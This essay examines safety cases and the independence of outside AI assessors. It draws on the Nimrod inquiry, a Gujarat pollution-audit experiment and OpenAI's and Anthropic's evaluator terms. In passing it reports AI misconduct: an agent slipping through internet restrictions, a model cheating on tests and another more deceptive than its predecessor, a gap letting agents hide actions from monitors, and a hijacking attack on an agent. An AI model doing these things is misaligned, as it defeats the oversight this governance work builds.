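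Now suppose the company had worked from a checklist that required it to consult security experts about how break-ins happen, run 90 test tasks, give specialists three weeks with the model and confirm that customers cannot connect it to other software. The company has done all four, so it passes, and a reviewer checking the list has no reason to mention deceptive emails. In the safety case, the company had to state that its three steps cover what an amateur needs, and a reviewer can dispute that statement. But if the reviewer doesn't think of the emails either, the safety case will pass too.

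### How AI developers use them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published several example safety arguments for others to follow. Its *Safety Cases* lists five publications from December 2024 to June 2025. The earliest, written with GovAI, is a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Later ones cover misuse safeguards and "AI control", which refers to measures meant to contain a model even if it tries to get around them. One sketches an argument that a model is aligned because it was trained through debates in which AI systems point out the flaws in each other's answers.

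These safety cases are templates, sketches and examples. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its 2024 sketches to map uncertainties and open problems, and warned readers in *Safety cases at AISI* not to expect high confidence from them. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that safety cases can help developers put their frameworks into action. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to keep a risk acceptable, and a safety case would explain why a particular model meets that promise. AISI does not require anyone to write a safety case. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said that it wanted to contribute to technical standards and was not seeking to mandate requirements.

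Anthropic's Risk Reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases. The first, published in February 2026, runs to more than 100 pages and has a redacted appendix. In it, the company assesses how far its AI systems pose several kinds of catastrophic risk, given what the models can do and what protections are in place. Unlike a safety case, which is meant to show that a system is safe enough, a Risk Report is meant to estimate the danger. This makes it a little easier for its writers to reach an unwelcome answer, though they still work for the company whose models they are assessing.

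When it introduced the reports, Anthropic said that outside reviewers should know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest and see the report with few or no redactions. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and required Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The policy still does not require a review for most reports.

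METR's published review of the section on automated research shows why a written argument is useful to examine. METR could accept the main claim, that catastrophic risk was low, while doubting a supporting claim about the early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore learned where its case might fail as its models improved.

OpenAI wants to apply written arguments earlier, during training. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety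 case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and stop training if those limits are exceeded. They should also attack their own containment systems to find gaps, store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, and monitor agents as they work. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

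According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also proposes that several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that any of them can veto the training run. Under the guidelines, the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

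Much of this is a list. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a good one and thinks developers would be far safer if they followed all of it. But he worries about the habit of listing dangers and dealing with them one at a time, and he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. To make that case, OpenAI's contributors would have to explain why the measures are enough together, including for failures that none of them was designed to catch.

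By November 18, OpenAI had begun using safety cases internally, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release. Its leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

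### The Nimrod inquiry

A safety case can be as empty as a completed checklist. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. It published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had written it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire danger, and that the ministry could then have dealt with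 it and avoided the accident.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and it had not properly assessed the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct. The ministry had also hired another defence company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

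Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for evidence against it, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Other pressures probably made this worse. In a 2013 speech, published by Judiciary UK as *PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, he also pointed to the reorganisation and funding cuts that had distracted the ministry, and to its decision to outsource the work.

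Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of them to clarify who was responsible for what and to simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them. The ministry set up a new regulator for military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the danger instead of presuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, proportionate, easy to understand and written by people who knew the system, not routinely handed to consultants. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his list of common faults, which begins with excessive length. He also recommended discouraging the widespread use of PowerPoint (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

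AI developers face a similar temptation. If ten earlier models caused no catastrophe, the staff who write the case for the eleventh may treat it as safe even though it can do things the others could not. Their task is also harder. Fuel near a hot duct is an ordinary hazard that competent engineers could have found by inspecting the aircraft, whereas a conscientious AI developer might still not know where to look.

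### Arguments compared with lists

Supporters of safety cases value their flexibility. *Safety Cases Explained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that two companies can support the same claim by different methods and change those methods as the technology changes. A company also has a reason to develop better tests and safeguards, because they would make its case more convincing. Under a fixed list, it would get no credit for a better test until somebody revised the list.

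An unforeseen hazard can also force a developer to revise its safety case. If researchers discover in May that models can hide messages to one another in ordinary text, a developer that claims its monitors can read all communication between agents has to revise that claim, whereas a developer with a checklist from January can keep ticking the same boxes. This benefit depends on someone keeping the case up to date. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, after which Britain required safety cases offshore. In a later inquiry, quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, he said that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not "an end in themselves".

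However, a long argument can be weaker than it looks, because small doubts about each claim add up even when each page seems persuasive on its own. If a reader is 90% confident in each of the three sub-claims about M, and errors in them are independent, the reader should be only about 73% confident that all three are true. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, the figure falls to about 60%. The top claim might still be true if a sub-claim is false, but the company would need another reason to believe it.

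Safety cases also tend to favour the conclusion the company wants. The company decides which evidence to present and how to connect it, and it usually starts writing because it wants permission to proceed. A reader needs expertise to notice what is missing. Almost anyone could check the four items on the list for M in an afternoon, but judging whether three weeks of testing revealed M's real abilities takes experience with similar work, which few people have.

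There is also little evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness in regulatory oversight, and note criticism that poor safety cases have contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach. Evidence is scarce partly because accidents are rare and because industries that require safety cases also take other precautions. This is a reason to doubt that replacing lists with safety cases would make AI companies much safer, though it does not show that lists are better.

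Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks the problem is more serious for AI. He is discussing proposals under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must otherwise halt development until it answers their concerns. His main objection can be put in four steps:

1. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
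2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements.
3. Companies will be under great pressure to continue.
4. Auditors will probably end up approving dangerous models, and companies will carry on much as before but with a stamp of approval.

The first step of Westover's argument matters most. If he is right about it, auditors should logically reject every safety case for a dangerous model, which would amount to a halt. Westover expects commercial pressure to prevent that. The Nimrod partly supports his prediction, since a customer and an adviser both accepted a safety case that left most hazards unresolved. But OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, which suggests that companies can sometimes resist the pressure. OpenAI at least had measurements to justify its decision. It would be harder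 to hold back a model that passed every test but whose developers could not explain why they should trust it.

Westover also objects that a check before deployment comes too late. He compares it to a driver who waits until the edge of a cliff to brake, when the brakes may work less well than expected. OpenAI's proposal partly meets this objection because it applies during training. It does not address his other example, in which a thief steals research ideas from a company that has not built or released anything dangerous.

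Long, who studies safety engineering at the University of York, raises a problem with the method. Safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use in a specified environment, and leave out deliberate attacks. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some will try to misuse it. A sufficiently capable model may also change its environment, for instance by getting onto the internet. Engineers would then have trouble defining the uses and environment that the rest of their argument depends on.

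### What makes a case harder to fake

Independent challenge is the most common remedy. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. Reviewers also need time to read the case, access to run their own tests and a reason to look for faults. METR and Redwood Research showed the value of independent challenge in a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That weakness would have undermined any safety case that relied on complete monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

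A company's safety claims are easier for a reviewer to check when they are specific enough to be disproved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research has agreed to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim. The first would be much harder to disprove, because the effects of training are difficult to trace.

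Companies should also say, before they see the results, what would make them reject their own safety case. The company releasing M might commit to withholding it if it solved more than two of 300 tasks, or if a reviewer identified a plausible but untested route into a network. Staff with a launch date can otherwise find a reason to discount each bad result, but a commitment would make them explain publicly why they had changed the rule. Britain's Ministry of Defence now has guidance on what to do if a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, an outcome that the people working on the Nimrod seem hardly to have considered.

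Somebody outside the project also has to apply the grounds for rejection. OpenAI's proposed vetoes would help, but only senior employees would hold them. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not make the decision alone. More vetoes would mean more delays over weak objections, but that seems acceptable when a training run could endanger people outside the company.

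Shorter documents help as long as companies cut the right parts. A director can read a ten-page argument closely and follow a reference to the test data where something looks doubtful, but may only skim a Risk Report of more than 100 pages. However, if a company shortened M's case by removing the assumption about connected software, it would hide one of the points most worth challenging. Companies can cut background and repeated descriptions of their policies, but they should keep assumptions, failed tests and dissenting opinions in the main text.

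The most promising approach is to combine a safety case with a few fixed controls. For M, software could check that the released version matches the tested one, keep logs that the testing team cannot edit, and withdraw the model after six months unless somebody renews the case. These controls would work even if the company's argument were wrong, and a reviewer could check them without expertise in hacking. The list should stay short, because every extra item gives staff more to complete and makes the argument look less necessary.

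OpenAI requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A central system called Control Room must also give permission before a model can generate an answer, and it can stop a job within 35 seconds. A fast agent may still do damage in that time, and OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research jobs until it is working again. People still have to judge whether a safety case is good enough for a job to start.

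## Who chooses, pays and edits the checker

Outsiders who audit an AI developer or judge its safety case work on terms that somebody has set, and that has nearly always been the developer. How independent they are depends on who holds five powers:

- selecting the checker and deciding whether to invite it back;
- paying it;
- setting its scope, meaning the models, dates and questions it may examine;
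- controlling its access to staff and records;
- deciding what it may publish, and when.

A checker can be independent of the developer in one of these respects and dependent on it in another. A government inspector on a public salary has no financial tie to the developer, but she will miss a great deal if she sees only the files it hands over. A consulting firm whose contract lets it read everything and publish what it likes might still soften its report in the hope of being hired again.

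When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it told readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said both sides informally understood that this review was only meant to catch confidential information, and that it hadn't led METR to change any conclusions or soften any wording. METR was also free to publish any part of the work that relied only on public information.

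METR reported in the post that Sol had cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not use its power to approve posts to suppress criticism. However, the public sees only the posts OpenAI approves, so it cannot tell what the company would have done about a finding that threatened a launch.

### An experiment with factory auditors

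The best evidence on what happens when the audited company loses these powers comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons and measured the plant's air and water pollutants. The system already had several safeguards. Each audit team needed people with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

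The audits were still poor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo's team took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

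1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

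Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false numbers were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a violation or a suspiciously clean result. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

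In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the new rules with its own work under the old ones, so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms. The same firms apparently reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them and somebody might repeat their measurements.

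Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, including cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo's team argues that they depend on one another. If the pool paid well but nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe the auditor to report a pass. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own in the second year.

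### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from textiles in several ways that matter.

A second team can check some AI tests by repeating them, much as a second engineer can measure a pollutant's concentration again with the same equipment. Rerunning a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same saved version of the model would expose an assessor who had invented the results. But two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and a bonus for matching the other team's opinion would reward them for giving the conventional answer. Paying assessors for accuracy is therefore a bad idea for most judgements about alignment.

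AI also has far fewer auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, any of which could take the same readings at any plant. Perhaps a dozen organisations could assess a frontier AI model in depth, and they specialise, so it would make little sense to pick one at random and send a biosecurity group to examine how a company monitors its coding agents. A lottery can still work with few assessors, because an assessor gains nothing from being lenient if leniency cannot affect the draw. But the companies must have no say in who enters it. Removing one strict assessor from a pool of four would make a company much more likely to draw a lenient one, while removing one from a pool of 42 would make little difference.

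The assessor and the developer are likely to have dealings outside the audit. The Gujarat firms that worked under both rules did so at different plants, but an AI evaluator might draw a developer in the lottery while also relying on it for early access to models, joint research or free computing credits, such as those OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the developer.

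Nobody could repeat the experiment, because there are only a handful of developers. If five companies tried a new system and two published better reports, the improvement might have come from new managers, a lawsuit or chance.

The lesson about incentives also applies to AI, since it isn't specific to pollution. Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited their workload and forced plants to change firms, and nearly a third of the results were still false passes. Those rules did little while plants still hired and paid their auditors. However, the Gujarat auditors' main failing was reporting false numbers, and nobody has shown that the leading AI evaluators do this. More often, the company decides what the evaluators see and what they may publish, and neither assigning them by lottery nor paying them from a central pool would change that.

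### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026 that it had signed agreements with four organisations, whose staff would work as embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work within a company for a period, with some of the access its employees have. The company said the programme would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

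| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own checks may have missed | One training run in the first phase |
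| Transluce | Gaps and weaknesses in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models after their initial training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four, but they differ in other respects. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI picked. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring a second time. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings go first to OpenAI's staff, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire's decision suggests that it values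 its autonomy. But an assessor whose client might one day buy it has a financial interest in the relationship that disclosing its fee would not reveal.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

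OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

Interviews are more restricted. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

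Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not tell readers what the engineer said.

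This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken, and a report that repeats office gossip could damage a company over something that never happened. Asking for attestation also gives OpenAI a chance to produce a record that Apollo has missed. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo makes the refusal public, that hurts OpenAI somewhat, because readers will wonder what it refused to confirm.

But when Apollo asks for an attestation, it may reveal its source. If OpenAI has approved ten people for interview and only two of them work on monitoring, a request about the lost weekend narrows the possible sources to two. An engineer who expects this may not mention the weekend. The terms would protect employees better if Apollo could send such requests to a board committee or an outside lawyer, who would check the fact without telling managers where it came from.

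### The pledge of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Critics said the November terms were much narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She said employees help an outside researcher find blind spots.

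Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It also reports that OpenAI conceded, in its own footnote, that METR's work would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted outside experimenters to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

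OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work for frontier models, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company has also said assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation requires them, which is more access than most outside testers have had.

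The critics are right that this is not the employee-like access that was pledged, in any ordinary sense, because an employee does not need management's permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. But the pledge was also a poor standard for independence, because it covered only one of the five powers. Apollo can read fewer internal records than an ordinary employee, but it has a contractual right to publish two reports, whereas an employee can publish almost nothing about those records. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome a voluntary programme with good assessors while pointing out that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning the September pledge, and he worries that this is because it is retreating to the Accord, the weaker of the two.

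### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic made its own pledge in September and began to carry it out a month later by giving METR employee-like access, which it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

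METR will publish its results, and Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the withheld text. These terms are much better than those METR had earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and in June METR needed OpenAI's approval for the whole Sol post.

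Anthropic did not offer this freedom from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose limits on access and redactions.

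A company without a veto can still redact a lot of an outside evaluator's report, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The right to publish conclusions is valuable, but sceptical readers also need to see enough of the evidence to challenge those conclusions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers the company is building. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier see less, conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more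 access and broader publication rights after the review. This could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic would decide after reading the review.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. It is less strict about selection, since it decides which evaluators come in and at which tier, just as OpenAI chose its four assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable for METR's daily work, which comes with desks and laptops. But Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it, while a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

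### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A company also has power over the people who talk to its assessors, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni said he had worked on the investigation too.

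Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies ever doing.

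Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says she had needed the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had each violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who say the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter. OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI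 to keep working with independent evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and the company said it agreed.

Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence, and METR declined to comment. The accounts may partly overlap. A researcher whose job is to explain an incident to investigators could easily share a detail that he considers necessary and his employer considers secret, and they could both be sincere. The policy breach could also be a pretext for the firings. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but their belief is better evidence of the company's reputation than of what happened.

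The dismissals damage future investigations whoever is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An OpenAI employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot know what is safe to tell an assessor, so the cautious response is to say very little. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. METR is one of the four assessors, although its brief is narrower than it wanted.

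### Remedies and the powers they move

People have proposed several ways to make checkers more independent. Each would take a different power away from the developer.

| Remedy | Power it moves | What the developer could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment | Selection, scope, access and publication |
| Assignment by a public body | Selection | Access and publication, unless the law covers them |
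| Register or licence for auditors | Part of selection | The choice among registered auditors, and most other terms |
| Fixed publication rights | Publication | Selection, payment, scope and access |
| Whistleblower protection | Part of access to staff | Access to records, and everything else |
| Government evaluators | Selection and payment | Scope and access, if cooperation is voluntary |

### Paying from a common pool

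Under pooled funding, every developer above a certain size would pay into a fund that pays the assessors. If five developers each needed a yearly audit costing $2 million, the fund would need $10 million a year, which companies of that size could easily afford.

Deciding who runs the pool is harder. If the developers sit on its board, they can reward lenient assessors collectively instead of separately, and an assessor who angers one developer may lose work at all five. A fund that pays a flat fee regardless of quality may also attract assessors who do as little as possible, which is why the Gujarat design included repeat readings. A pool would help most with commercial auditors, who need clients. A nonprofit funded by donations may be hurt less by losing a developer's fee than by losing access to its models.

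### Letting a public body assign assessors

A public body could choose the assessor, either by lottery among qualified organisations or by matching their skills to the work. This would remove the reward for leniency that did so much damage in Gujarat, and would do the most to make a company credible to people who distrust it.

Having a body appoint the assessor could also be slow. Suppose the body takes 60 days to appoint an assessor and clear its staff to handle secrets, and a developer releases a new model every two months. The next model would be ready before the assessor had started on the last one. The body could avoid this by appointing an assessor to each company for a fixed term instead of for each model, but people who work together for years tend to start seeing things the same way. Gujarat limited such relationships to three years, which seems a reasonable compromise.

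Officials would also need to know which assessor suits which problem, and most people with that knowledge work for the assessors or the developers. Qualified assessors are so scarce that a body that excluded everyone with a tie to the industry might have nobody left to appoint.

### Registering and licensing auditors

California legislators have proposed both a register of AI auditors and something closer to a licence. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting certain audits, and would give the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A register is cheap to run and makes it harder for an auditor with a record of bad work to start again unnoticed. But it does little more than list auditors, so a developer could still pick the most obliging one.

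SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further by proposing that the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models or developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The proposal appeals to supporters because specialist bodies can update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. The legal protection would also give developers a reason to accept scrutiny that no law requires.

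However, the legal protection makes the choice of certifier more valuable, which could bring back the problem from Gujarat. If several certifiers compete and each developer picks its own, a certifier that is easy to satisfy will attract business. The attorney general could withdraw a lax certifier's designation, but would first have to discover that it was lax, perhaps only after a certified model had hurt somebody. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but that threat did not make them honest.

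The licensing body may itself come to serve the industry, a problem economists call regulatory capture. It would have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to. Developers would comment on every draft standard, while the public rarely would. Established auditors would have a reason to support expensive entry requirements that keep out a small group that often finds embarrassing problems. Publishing the body's decisions and barring its officials from joining a developer for some years after they leave would help, though the bar would make it even harder to hire good people.

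### Guaranteeing the right to publish

A law or standard contract could guarantee assessors the right to publish their conclusions by a fixed date. The company could remove only specified kinds of information, and the assessor could say how much was removed and whether it agreed with the removals. Anthropic's terms with METR already come close to this, so the arrangement is feasible, and it would not require a new agency.

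The main objection is that companies may share less with an assessor they cannot stop from publishing. METR itself sees value in letting developers share technical details in confidence, and thinks it reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. Keeping some details secret can also serve the public, because a paragraph that explains exactly how a company sped up its research could help a less careful rival do the same.

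Disputes over redactions are therefore unavoidable, and so far the company wins them by default. A retired judge or a security-cleared expert could read the disputed passage and decide within two weeks. This would delay publication a little, but much less than an open-ended negotiation that the company benefits from prolonging.

### Protecting staff who talk to assessors

California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report violations to certain recipients, but those recipients do not include outside assessors invited by the company. A legislature could add these assessors, so that answering their questions in good faith would not count as a breach of confidentiality.

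Developers could object that a careless or malicious employee might then hand over anything, including model weights, and claim to be cooperating. The protection could exclude weights and passwords, and apply only to assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Proving why someone was dismissed is harder, because an employer can usually find another reason, and the employee may need years in court to show that it was a pretext. Such a law would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI quickly, but it could have given the three researchers a legal way to pursue it, and would have told their colleagues in advance what they were free to say.

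### Sending government evaluators

Public employees do not depend on a developer for their salaries or next contract, and they can be good at the work. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time.

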